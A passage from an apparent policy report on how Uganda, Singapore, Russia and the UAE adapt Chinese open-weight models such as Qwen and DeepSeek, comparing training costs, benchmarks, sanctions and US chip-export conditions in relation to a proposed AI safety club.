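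Sunflower also has political biases that translation scores do not measure. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked it political questions in Luganda, three times each. Some answers were balanced, including those on the history of Taiwan. Others followed the Chinese government's line, such as by calling China a democracy. When asked why Ugandan members of parliament earn so much, Sunflower attributed their pay to hard work, whereas Qwen's answers readily mention that the pay is controversial. This difference suggests that local training, or just the change of language, can add a bias that the base model lacks. A few questions cannot separate these causes, but they show that a government with its own model has to check it for political bias as well as grammar.

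### What adaptation costs

Continued pretraining of the larger Sunflower model took about 8 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or 64 chip-hours. The smaller one took 6 hours on four chips, or 24 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, the larger run would cost about $260.

Training the base model was a different kind of undertaking. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a model at six times its parameters times its training tokens. According to TechNode (2025), Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, which gives

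6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations.

The table compares this with Sunflower and with a Singaporean version of the same base model, which was trained on a further 100 billion tokens. The figure of 64 chip-hours is reported, while the other two entries in that column are estimates that assume each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

| Training run | Text | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
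|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B from scratch | 36 trillion tokens | 7 × 10^24 | 4.8 million | $19 million |
| Singapore's adaptation | 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10^22 | 13,000 | $53,000 |
| Uganda's adaptation | 750 million characters | under 1.5 × 10^20 | 64 | $260 |

On these figures, training from scratch took about 75,000 times as much computing as Uganda's adaptation. All three costs exclude salaries, failed experiments and the later stages of training. Sunbird's largest missing cost is probably gathering the text, since scanning books, transcribing radio and paying translators takes far longer than the afternoon of training on rented chips.

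Developers who train from scratch on a small budget have to settle for a small model. The South African start-up Vambo AI trained one for 12 African languages, plus English and French, and released it in October 2026. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), it has 1.5 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as the larger Sunflower model. Vambo AI could choose all of the training data, which Sunbird could not, but it had to forgo what a larger model learns from trillions of tokens that someone else has paid to process.

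The difference in training compute also matters for safety rules that depend on compute thresholds. The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues would license models trained with more than 10^24 operations. Alibaba's training of Qwen3-32B exceeded that threshold, while the adaptations in Singapore and Uganda were far below it. Uganda's run was even below 10^21, the strictest threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found in any proposal. A club that relied on such thresholds could regulate these national models only through the developer of the base model, and could not regulate them at all if that developer was in a country that had not joined.

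### Singapore's several base models

Singapore has more money and engineers than Uganda. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes the SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network) models with funding from the National Research Foundation. The project began in November 2022, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, and local businesses and non-profit organisations use its models.

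In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version built on Qwen3-32B, which TechNode reported as a move away from Meta's Llama. Alibaba gave technical support and trained the model on the extra 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and did the testing. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM* (2025), the model led SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. TechNode specified that it ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters. AI Singapore runs that leaderboard itself. The ranking also excludes closed models, so it cannot show what Singapore would lose without them.

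AI Singapore has widened its choice of suppliers rather than moved away from its earlier ones. It built its previous generation of models on two American bases, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, as Ong, Montalan and colleagues describe. GovInsider now lists versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, a Swiss model. If one supplier stopped publishing, the programme would still have recent work on the others. Sharma calls this mixing of American and Chinese bases a sophisticated hedge.

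The next Qwen version shows how a hedge can weaken. AI Singapore built *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, released in May 2026, from a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, which it trained by distillation from a Qwen model with 397 billion. The small model learned to match the probability that the large one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than finished answers, and matching them is easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens, as models from one family usually do. A team that uses a Qwen model as the teacher therefore has a technical reason to choose another Qwen model as the student. Companies that sell closed models rarely reveal these probabilities in full, so a large open model is useful as a teacher even to a country that never offers it to the public.

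The resulting model needs about 51 gigabytes of memory, which is little by the standards of the field and fits on one high-end chip. AI Singapore measured 70 tokens a second for a single user on an Nvidia H200 and 49 on an older H100. Alibaba Cloud (2025) advertised the November version as able to run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. A ministry could afford either the chip or the laptop, though serving millions of people at once would take many more chips.

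AI Singapore also warns that it has not aligned the model for safety or tested it against hostile prompts, and leaves both tasks to users of the weights. AI Singapore is a well-funded public body in one of the world's best-administered states, so governments with fewer staff are unlikely to do better by themselves. A supplier that did this work for its partners would offer something that free weights lack, and might find it easier to attach conditions to that service than to the model.

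### Sunbird's use of Google's Gemma

Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026) that African developers who use Chinese models are choosing the best option available, not China, and would use an American model if it suited them better. Her main example is Sunflower, whose developer turned to Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work.

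She gives practical reasons for this. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, and they fit on phones. They can also learn to handle speech, which helps where many people cannot read well. Sunbird had already added speech input to its Qwen-based model, but only by attaching a separate component. *Sunflower-Speech* uses a small network to connect the 32-billion-parameter model to an audio encoder from OpenAI's open Whisper model, and the combination is far too big for a phone.

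The Gemma version, Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, is still a preview. It covers 69 languages and accepts up to 30 seconds of audio at a time. In speech tests across 51 languages, it averaged about 47 errors per 100 words, compared with 16 in Swahili. It was downloaded 426 times from Hugging Face in a month, so it has few users so far, even allowing for how poorly downloads measure use.

Sunbird kept working with Qwen after what Munga calls a switch. It has published a preview of *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, which handles text in 67 languages and translates better than the Gemma version. On the same test set, its chrF score averages 0.565 for Luganda, against 0.474 for the Gemma version. For Acholi the scores are 0.486 and 0.352, and for Swahili 0.672 and 0.620. The Qwen model is several times larger, so the scores don't show which company makes better models. Sunbird seems to use Gemma where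 a model has to be small and understand speech, and Qwen where the quality of the text matters most.

This supports Munga's main claim better than a complete switch would. A developer that was loyal to China, or locked in, would not have built on both model families. Sunbird could because its most valuable asset, the text it collected, works with any base model, and retraining takes hours. Price seems to matter at least as much elsewhere. Christian Guntur Lebang of Lab45, a think tank in Jakarta, told The Wire China that Indonesian developers consider Claude better but will always pick the cheapest model.

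Her argument is weaker for large models. Tze Jin Shee, a specialist at the Malaysian consultancy Entermind AI, told The Wire China in 2026 that his firm wanted the biggest model available and that no Western open model met that need. The article compares DeepSeek V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, to Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b narrows the gap a little. Developers can choose between American and Chinese weights for a small translation model, but they have had far fewer American options for an open model close to the frontier.

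Sharma accepts that dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, because a ministry might be able to retrain on an American model next quarter. She expects switching to become harder as adapted models, software tools and trained engineers build up around one model family, and she thinks a country will stay mainly because it needs the next release. Singapore's distillation from one Qwen model into another fits her account, but Sunbird's easy use of two families is evidence against it, at least for small models.

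Munga wants the United States to offer products that can compete with China's open models. Publishing better American weights would reduce China's influence, but it would also reduce what a safety club could demand in return for access, just as a better Chinese open model would. Cheaper access to closed models would let the club demand more, because access would become more valuable and the supplier could still withhold it. American policymakers who want both to displace Qwen and to keep access conditional therefore have partly conflicting aims.

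### What the three countries still get from American firms

For particular jobs, these projects have made the three states independent of American suppliers. Sunbird AI has published compressed versions of its model (*Sunflower-14B-GGUF*) that run on an ordinary processor without a specialised AI chip. A district office in Uganda with one of these on its own computer could keep translating documents even if every foreign company cut the country off, so it would pass the week-long disconnection test.

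Beyond such jobs, American companies are involved in nearly every stage. The Ugandan team used Nvidia chips for its models' continued pretraining, and an American charity was among the funders. The team transcribed the radio broadcasts with a version of OpenAI's Whisper and produced the machine translations with a version of a Meta model. Both of these models are open, so nobody could withdraw them, but access to new chips and grants can end. Sharma notes that African projects of this kind rely heavily on American clouds and grants, and Africa's shortage of chips makes a rented data centre hard to replace.

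Singapore's dependence is mainly on hardware. AI Singapore publishes its latest model's running speeds only for Nvidia chips, and it uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to grade the model's conversations. Singaporean developers also use closed American products. Alvin Yap, whose company Alteredverse makes virtual worlds, told The Wire China that his engineers write software with Anthropic's Claude Code and use Qwen to give their characters personality. He estimated that half of Singapore's AI developers were testing both Chinese and Western models and the other half used only Western ones.

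Of the three countries, Malaysia buys the most AI technology. Its 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as the main companies building AI infrastructure and running education programmes, and mentions no Chinese company. The digital ministry is giving more civil servants Google's AI tools and has training partnerships with Microsoft and Oracle. Lee told The Wire China that the government wants both an American and a Chinese ecosystem, from chips upwards, so that it can profit from both. But Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, warned that a formal agreement with Alibaba or Huawei would attract unwelcome attention from American officials. A Malaysian company can download Alibaba's Qwen without signing an agreement, which may be part of why Chinese open-weight models have spread there more easily than Chinese hardware.

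A cut-off would therefore hurt the three countries in different ways and at different speeds. Chips already installed in each country and existing copies of the models would keep working. Malaysian civil servants would lose Google's tools at once, and Sunbird would lose any American cloud it uses to train new versions. YTL could keep running Ilmu for years, but it would fall behind as its Nvidia chips aged and it could not buy the next generation.

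## Russia and Iran: states cut off from American AI

Russia and Iran are already cut off from American AI, as Malaysia, Singapore and Uganda might one day be. The United States has embargoed nearly all trade with Iran, including most services, since 1995. Since February 2022 it has required licences to send advanced chips to Russia, and it usually refuses them. In 2024 it barred American companies from selling Russian customers cloud services for business-management and design software. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in either country.

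No supplier has publicly offered to lift these restrictions in return for safety commitments. Studying Russia and Iran can therefore show how far open-weight models replace American AI, but not which conditions an excluded state would accept for access.

### T-Bank's models and Alibaba's weights

Four companies lead the development of large models in Russia, according to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026). They are the state-controlled bank Sber, the online bank T-Bank, the internet company Yandex and the telecoms company MTS. T-Bank is the most open about using Chinese weights. It built *T-pro-it-1.0* on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, then started again from Qwen3-32B for the next version, which is the same base model that Singapore and Uganda adapted.

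*T-pro 2.0* (2025), by the Gen-T Team at T-Bank's technology arm, describes how the team did this. It first changed how the model divides text into tokens, replacing 34,000 rarely used tokens with pieces of Cyrillic words. This reduced the average word across eight languages written in Cyrillic from 3.63 tokens to 2.71. The team then trained the altered model on 40 billion tokens of instructions and answers, fine-tuned it on about 500,000 selected examples, and finally trained it to prefer the better of two answers to each of 100,000 requests.

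T-Bank also used Chinese models at nearly every later stage. A larger Qwen model rewrote the answers in the 40 billion tokens. Qwen and DeepSeek models produced candidate answers for the fine-tuning examples, and an adapted copy of Qwen3-32B scored those answers. T-Bank thus combined fine-tuning with distillation, and it did not need permission for either.

Training on the 40 billion tokens took about 8 × 10^21 operations, by the rule of thumb used earlier for Singapore and Uganda. That is one nine-hundredth of the computation Alibaba used to train the base model, and amounts to roughly 5,300 chip-hours, or four weeks on eight modern chips. Generating the training data would take additional computation, but a large company can obtain eight chips even under sanctions.

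The team compared the resulting model with its base model, closed American models and the Russian models of the time, using only Russian-language tests. Higher scores are better.

| Model | General knowledge (ruMMLU-Pro) | Conversation (Arena Hard Ru) | Olympiad maths (T-Math) | Graduate-level science (ruGPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro 2.0 | 0.697 | 91.1 | 0.541 | 0.591 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.677 | 84.0 | 0.529 | 0.606 |
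| OpenAI o4-mini | – | 95.6 | 0.634 | 0.773 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.714 | 85.1 | 0.106 | 0.510 |
| Sber GigaChat 2 Max | 0.649 | 61.4 | 0.142 | 0.475 |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | 0.604 | 19.1 | 0.130 | 0.354 |

T-Bank's training made T-pro better at conversation in Russian but barely changed its mathematics, and its science score fell slightly, so its reasoning ability came from Alibaba's original model. The conversation scores may be too high, because a DeepSeek model graded the conversations and T-pro was trained partly on DeepSeek's answers. Even so, adapting a Chinese model produced something much better at mathematics than either Sber or Yandex had at the time, though it was still behind o4-mini, a small closed model from April 2025.

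### Yandex's change of method

Yandex appears to have moved from adapting foreign weights to training its own. According to LLM Reference's model directory *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, the company built its Alice AI LLM by training open-source weights extensively on its own data. The directory does not name the developer of the original weights, but the model's size is a strong clue to who it was.

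Alice AI LLM is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token. It has 235 billion parameters, according to Darth Sahara's report for the Russian technology site iXBT, *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (2026). It has about seven times as many active parameters as Yandex's newest model, which has 3 billion, according to *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ* (CNews, 2026). That comes to about 21 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Qwen is therefore the likely source, though the similar numbers are not proof.

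Yandex published the newest model in September 2026 and told CNews that it had built the model from scratch without foreign components. That may be true of the weights, but Yandex knew Alibaba's published designs well. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model's architecture did better than that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next for the same training budget. Both models have 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so Yandex probably started from Qwen3-Next's design and improved on it.

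On a programming test, Yandex's model scored 50.5, about the same as a recent Qwen base model (50.4) and higher than DeepSeek's V4 Flash base model (38.1). Yandex reported these figures itself and compared its model only with base models of modest size. It calls the model an experimental step toward a reasoning model for its Alice assistant.

### Sber's use of DeepSeek's design

Sber also trains its own weights, but its model files show a debt to DeepSeek. The repository for an earlier model, *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, which Sber published under the name ai-sage, includes code files with "deepseek" in their names that define how the model's layers fit together. *GigaChat Family* (Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the same family of models, credits separate teams with assembling the data and training the models from scratch, which would have been unnecessary if Sber had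 taken DeepSeek's weights.

Sber's larger models also resemble DeepSeek's. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, while DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion and 37 billion. Both use multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier text, and both are trained to predict several tokens at once. Sber refers its users to DeepSeek's instructions for running a model of this size. In *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber kept the compressed attention in some layers and replaced it in the others with a kind that needs less computation, which also grows more slowly as texts get longer.

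A company that reuses weights skips the main training run and then depends on the next release, as T-Bank did when it moved from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen3. Reusing a design saves years of experiments, but the company must still pay for the training run. If an American rule against Chinese weights could somehow reach Russia, it would have stopped T-Bank's method but not Sber's, because Sber needed only the published description and enough chips.

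In Sber's own tests, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is almost as good as DeepSeek V3.2, averaging 60.1 against 61.0 across 15 benchmarks. It is close on repairing real software (42.6 against 44.8) but far behind on command-line tasks (13.5 against 29.2). DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, and Sber's model was available by August 2026, so Sber took at most about eight months to nearly match it. By then, DeepSeek had moved on to V4.

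Sber published its successor, GigaChat 4, on 26 November 2026. It has 708 billion parameters and a licence that allows almost any use, but Faisal (2026) points out in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* that American sanctions on the bank limit who can benefit from the licence. According to a press release carried by ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), the model can work alone for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps.

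Comparisons with recent American closed models are scarcer. Yandex reported that its Alice AI LLM Flash did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56 per cent of business tasks, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026). That is a useful result for summarising documents, but GPT-5.4 mini is one of OpenAI's smaller models. Yandex also evidently had some way to obtain GPT-5.4 mini's answers for the comparison despite the restrictions.

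### Chinese models on Russian servers

Russian businesses don't have to wait for Russian companies to adapt Chinese models. They can use the originals on Russian clouds, and The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that they do so because these models are cheap and run on domestic infrastructure. Customers of MTS's cloud used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. (The figures for Qwen, GLM and Kimi alone add up to about 434 billion, so the total is approximate.)

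On Yandex's cloud platform, Qwen handled 21.2 per cent of tokens and DeepSeek 13.5 per cent. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models handled 7.5 per cent, even though OpenAI does not serve Russia.

This use is safer from a foreign cut-off than the DeepSeek chatbot popular in Iran, which runs on DeepSeek's own servers. The chatbot's popularity is not evidence that Iranian ministries or companies run Chinese weights themselves. But T-Bank's method is not specific to Russia, and an Iranian team with eight suitable chips and enough Persian text could follow it.

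### The shortage of chips

The Valdai Club, a Moscow think tank, found that open weights appeal to Russian companies particularly because Russia has long been short of computing power. Its report, summarised by Sputnik's Chinese service in *俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026), cites American limits on Nvidia chips as a constraint. The club hopes that Chinese experience of running models on mixed hardware will help Russian developers get more from the chips they have.

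Domestic chip manufacturing is of little help to Russia. *俄罗斯AI生态悄然演进* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, states that Russian factories can mass-produce only chips with features of 90 to 180 nanometres, which leading manufacturers achieved about two decades ago. It also places Russia's supercomputers outside the world's top hundred. However, companies do not have to submit their machines to such rankings, so Sber and Yandex may have more computing power than the rankings reflect.

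Sber certainly has access to fairly modern chips, because it trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in an 8-bit number format that Nvidia's A100 chips do not support. Nvidia launched its first data-centre chips with that format after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2022. Sber must therefore have obtained restricted chips, rented them abroad or used chips made in another country, most likely China.

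The designs of the Russian models reflect the shortage. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has about 40 per cent fewer parameters than the previous version, and Sber's sample instructions are for running it on 8 chips instead of 16. Yandex went further, with a model that has only 3 billion active parameters. The main stage of its training used 17.5 trillion tokens of text and took about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of what Qwen3-32B needed.

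Yandex could have done that on old equipment. It trained YaLM-100B, which it released in 2022, on 800 A100 chips over 65 days, according to the chip-rental company immers.cloud. If each A100 sustains 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second, the same cluster could have completed the main stage of training the 2026 model in about a month. Chip controls that tightened after 2022 could hardly have prevented that training. A model with ten times as many active parameters, trained on the same text, would have occupied the cluster for most of a year.

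It is harder to save chips when serving the public. T-Bank's demonstration supports about 20 simultaneous users on one Nvidia H100. Yandex's browser, which includes the Alice assistant, has 71 million monthly users, according to Huxiu. If 1 per cent of them used a model like T-pro at the same moment, the service would need about 35,000 H100s. A commercial service would fit more users on each chip than a demonstration tuned for quick replies, and a model with 3 billion active parameters needs about a tenth of T-pro's computation per token. Yandex can serve a large population with such a model, but most people would then get a much lighter model than the best available.

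Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects to register at least two "sovereign" models in spring 2027, and wants schools, hospitals and government offices to give Russian models priority. The magazine Profile (2026) tagged its report on his remarks, *Шадаев*, with "GPU shortage" and "lag of 6–8 months", which suggests roughly how far behind he thinks Russian models are. That fits Sber's lag behind DeepSeek, a Chinese open model. The lag behind the best American closed models is probably greater, and Sber's own scores show a large gap even with DeepSeek on long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

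The Russian government has also kept its access to foreign models. In June 2026 it dropped the idea of banning them, CNews reported in *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026). The AI law it passed in July lets organisations that already use foreign models keep them until September 2032, even where the rules will require Russian ones, according to a summary on the forum linux.org.ru, *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026). The six-year transition may indicate that the government lacks confidence in its domestic models.

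### Would Russia or Iran have joined a safety club?

A sceptic could reply that Chinese open-weight models do not weaken a safety club here, because Russia and Iran would never have joined one. Membership would mean letting outsiders certify how they regulate AI, and perhaps inspect data centres that also serve their armed forces. If a government objects to those terms more than it values any access it would gain, it would stay out however good the free models were.

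Russia's new law supports this view. Kuteynikov and Popovets find that it does less to manage the risks of AI than to support and control the companies that build large models. Developers who want its benefits must meet requirements on Russian ownership and conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Sber has compared building a domestic base model to a nuclear or space programme, as Vedomosti reported in *Сбербанк назвал открытые ИИ-модели инструментом влияния* (2026). Sber would profit from state funding for such a programme, but the comparison also shows how Russian institutions think about AI. A government that thinks this way would probably not let an American-led club decide what it may train.

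In 2015 Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, so an excluded state may agree to intrusive conditions if the offer is good enough. The United States left that agreement in 2018, so any Iranian government would have less trust in a similar promise about AI. The 2015 deal also worked at first because Iran could not easily replace what sanctions had taken from it. Because free AI models now exist, access to American ones would be a weak offer, though a reliable supply of chips might still be attractive enough.

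The sceptic is probably right about Russia under its present government, and in both countries Chinese weights have so far done more to reduce the effect of sanctions than to undermine any safety negotiation. This still matters to the states imposing the sanctions, which aim, among other things, to deny Russia military technology. A model that summarises contracts for a bank can also summarise intelligence reports for an army, and a developer that publishes the weights cannot allow one use and prevent the other.

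Exclusion also gives Russia a reason to help China. Valdai Club experts suggest that Russian developers could bring Chinese AI products into former Soviet markets. Some of those states can still buy American AI, and a Russian company that has already adapted Qwen to their languages would be well placed to sell them an alternative. T-Bank's new tokens, for example, reduce the number of tokens needed to encode Kazakh and Kyrgyz text as well as Russian.

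## The United Arab Emirates: American chips and Chinese weights

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had a choice that Russia and Iran did not. It could download Chinese weights, it had the money and staff to train its own models, and it could also buy American chips if it accepted Washington's conditions, which it did. Since the UAE did not need American permission to get a good model, its case helps show what the United States can still obtain by controlling chips.

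### K2 Think

In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati AI company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *K2-Think* that they started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so it allowed a fair test of their method.

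They first fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions from a public dataset. They then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempted each problem several times, and training made the successful attempts more likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy reached about 79 per cent after the first stage and 86 per cent after the second.

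In the finished system, another language model writes a short plan for each question, K2 Think produces three answers, and a judge model picks the best. These added steps raised the AIME score to 91 per cent. Across four sets of competition problems, the system averaged 68.0 per cent, compared with 67.2 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 64.4 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 80.2 for GPT-5.

These comparisons favour K2 Think, because its rivals gave one answer each without a plan or a judge. Cheng and colleagues report that K2 Think averages 63.6 per cent without those aids, slightly below DeepSeek V3.1. That is still impressive for a model with about a twentieth of DeepSeek's parameters.

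MBZUAI serves K2 Think on very large chips made by the American company Cerebras, which produce about 2,000 tokens a second. At that speed, a 32,000-token answer takes 16 seconds, compared with nearly three minutes on typical cloud hardware. K2 Think, the UAE's best-known use of Chinese weights, depended on American hardware from the day it was released.

### Later K2 models and Falcon

MBZUAI soon stopped using a Chinese base model, although it kept using other Chinese work.

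| Model | Released | Parameters | Where the weights came from | Chinese contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | The base model |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | Trained from scratch | Some of the training text |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | K2-V2 | Inherited from K2-V2 |
| K2-Horizon | September 2026 | Up to 375 billion | Trained from scratch | Parts of the design |

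MBZUAI trained K2-V2 on Nvidia H200 chips with about 15 trillion tokens, according to *K2-V2* (2025). By the usual rule of thumb, the training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-32B. The chips may not have been in the UAE, since a university can rent them abroad.

MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the reasoning model built on K2-V2 "fully sovereign". That is a fair description of the weights but less so of the training data. The K2-V2 team collected more than 250 million mathematics problems and had Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b write out solutions. Qwen models also wrote examples of different styles of reasoning. This distillation creates a weaker dependence than building on another developer's weights, because MBZUAI keeps the text whatever Alibaba does next.

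*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models, the largest of which uses 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token. Three of the smaller models use the main dimensions of Qwen3 models, and the two mixture-of-experts models use a design that DeepSeek published. Much like Sber in Russia, MBZUAI now trains its own weights using partly Chinese designs.

The largest K2-Horizon model ranked first or second on most coding and agentic tests against four open models from around the same time, but was weaker on expert-level science. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 47 points on its general index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). MBZUAI also published the training data and code, so a close partner of the United States is now adding to the free alternatives that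 other governments can use.

The UAE had trained large models from scratch before K2 Think. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in 2023 after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. Its Falcon-H1 models followed in 2025, with up to 34 billion parameters. The UAE could have managed without Qwen, which saved MBZUAI time, but it had no comparable substitute for American chips.

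### The campus and the chip licences

The Diffusion Framework would have placed the UAE in the middle tier of countries, with a national cap on chips, as The National (2025) noted. On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest outside the United States. G42 would build the campus and run it with American companies, starting with one gigawatt.

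The UAE wanted far more computing power than its national models needed. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, The National reported. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Qwen3-32B, that many chips could repeat K2-V2's entire training in under two hours if the work were divided perfectly among them.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. At Heim's ratio of chips to power, these would use only about 70 megawatts. The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy expects the first 500 megawatts of the campus to open in 2026, up from the 200 planned in Al Otaiba's *Statement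 by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025).

In July 2026 the United States replaced individual licences with a list of approved buyers. The official text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. Under BIS's current enforcement policy, this would have freed most buyers in the UAE from needing a licence for advanced chips. The exceptions would have been companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted only certain buyers:

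- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027.

Others can apply for approval, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The title of a Morgan Lewis law firm briefing, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), mentions both the higher status and the restriction on chips. The UAE gained trust as a military partner, but Washington kept the power to choose which Emirati companies could have chips.

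### The conditions the UAE accepted

The official announcements of May 2025 describe the conditions in general terms. The UAE promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion", meaning the transfer of chips or access to unauthorised users. The two governments would strengthen checks on customers, and the computing power would be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". (Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies.) Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* adds that the campus must meet "robust US security standards", without listing them.

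Under the July 2026 rule, G42 and Core42 must apply again to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule does not explain what that involves, but Washington is offering the UAE's leading AI company easier access to chips in exchange for becoming American.

G42 is also piloting a system, which the published terms did not require, that cryptographically tracks the work done on its chips and shows American partners in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the arrangement voluntary. Probably few national AI companies have let a foreign government look so closely into their data centres.

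Press reports and interviews are the main sources on the limits on work with China, since neither of the May 2025 announcements mentions China. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The newspaper reported two months later that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. The size of the chip supply first planned is also known only from press reports. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported a provisional agreement on 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

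None of these terms seems to have stopped the UAE from using Chinese weights. K2 Think appeared four months after the campus deal, and the Commerce Department still licensed chips to G42 two months later. Similarly, in Malaysia, American officials objected to a plan for Huawei's chips, while DeepSeek's model spread without much trouble.

### Why free weights did not get the UAE better terms

The UAE, a rich state with access to Chinese weights and good models of its own, still accepted intrusive conditions. The most a club can ask is F + K − O. Access to free models raised O, but K, the value of the chips, was so large that the maximum stayed high.

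The strategic view of bargaining that Binmore and colleagues tested helps explain this, because the UAE had no credible threat to leave. If it had rejected the American deal and used Qwen, it would have had a good model but no campus, and no Chinese company could have shipped it millions of chips in 2025.

G42 gave up its Chinese hardware and investments in 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese open models were much weaker. As the models improved, Washington asked for more, first American operators and then for G42 to become American. If better free models had reduced American bargaining power over the UAE, these later demands should have been lighter. But Washington was also offering far more chips by then, so the comparison cannot show how much more it might have asked for without the open models from Qwen and DeepSeek.

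One objection is that these conditions have little to do with AI safety. They concern who can use the chips, whether China can get access to them, and which country benefits. The closest to a safety condition is in a 2024 agreement between G42 and Microsoft that the two governments helped shape. According to the embassy, the agreement sets binding standards on "responsible AI" as well as cybersecurity, export controls and data protection.

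In tests by Cheng and colleagues, K2 Think behaved safely in only 47 per cent of cases involving help with cyberattacks, and MBZUAI released it anyway. The university later reported that K2 Think V2 refused 89.5 per cent of requests to write code that exploits security flaws. The published terms, in the May 2025 announcements and the July 2026 rule, did not require this improvement.

The objection is right about what the United States asked for, but the UAE would probably have accepted some safety conditions too. A government that lets foreigners monitor its data centres could presumably tolerate outside testing of its largest models. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would even use some of the same procedures, since it also relies on data centres knowing and reporting their customers. A ban on publishing powerful weights would be harder for the UAE to accept, because MBZUAI has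 built its reputation on openness.

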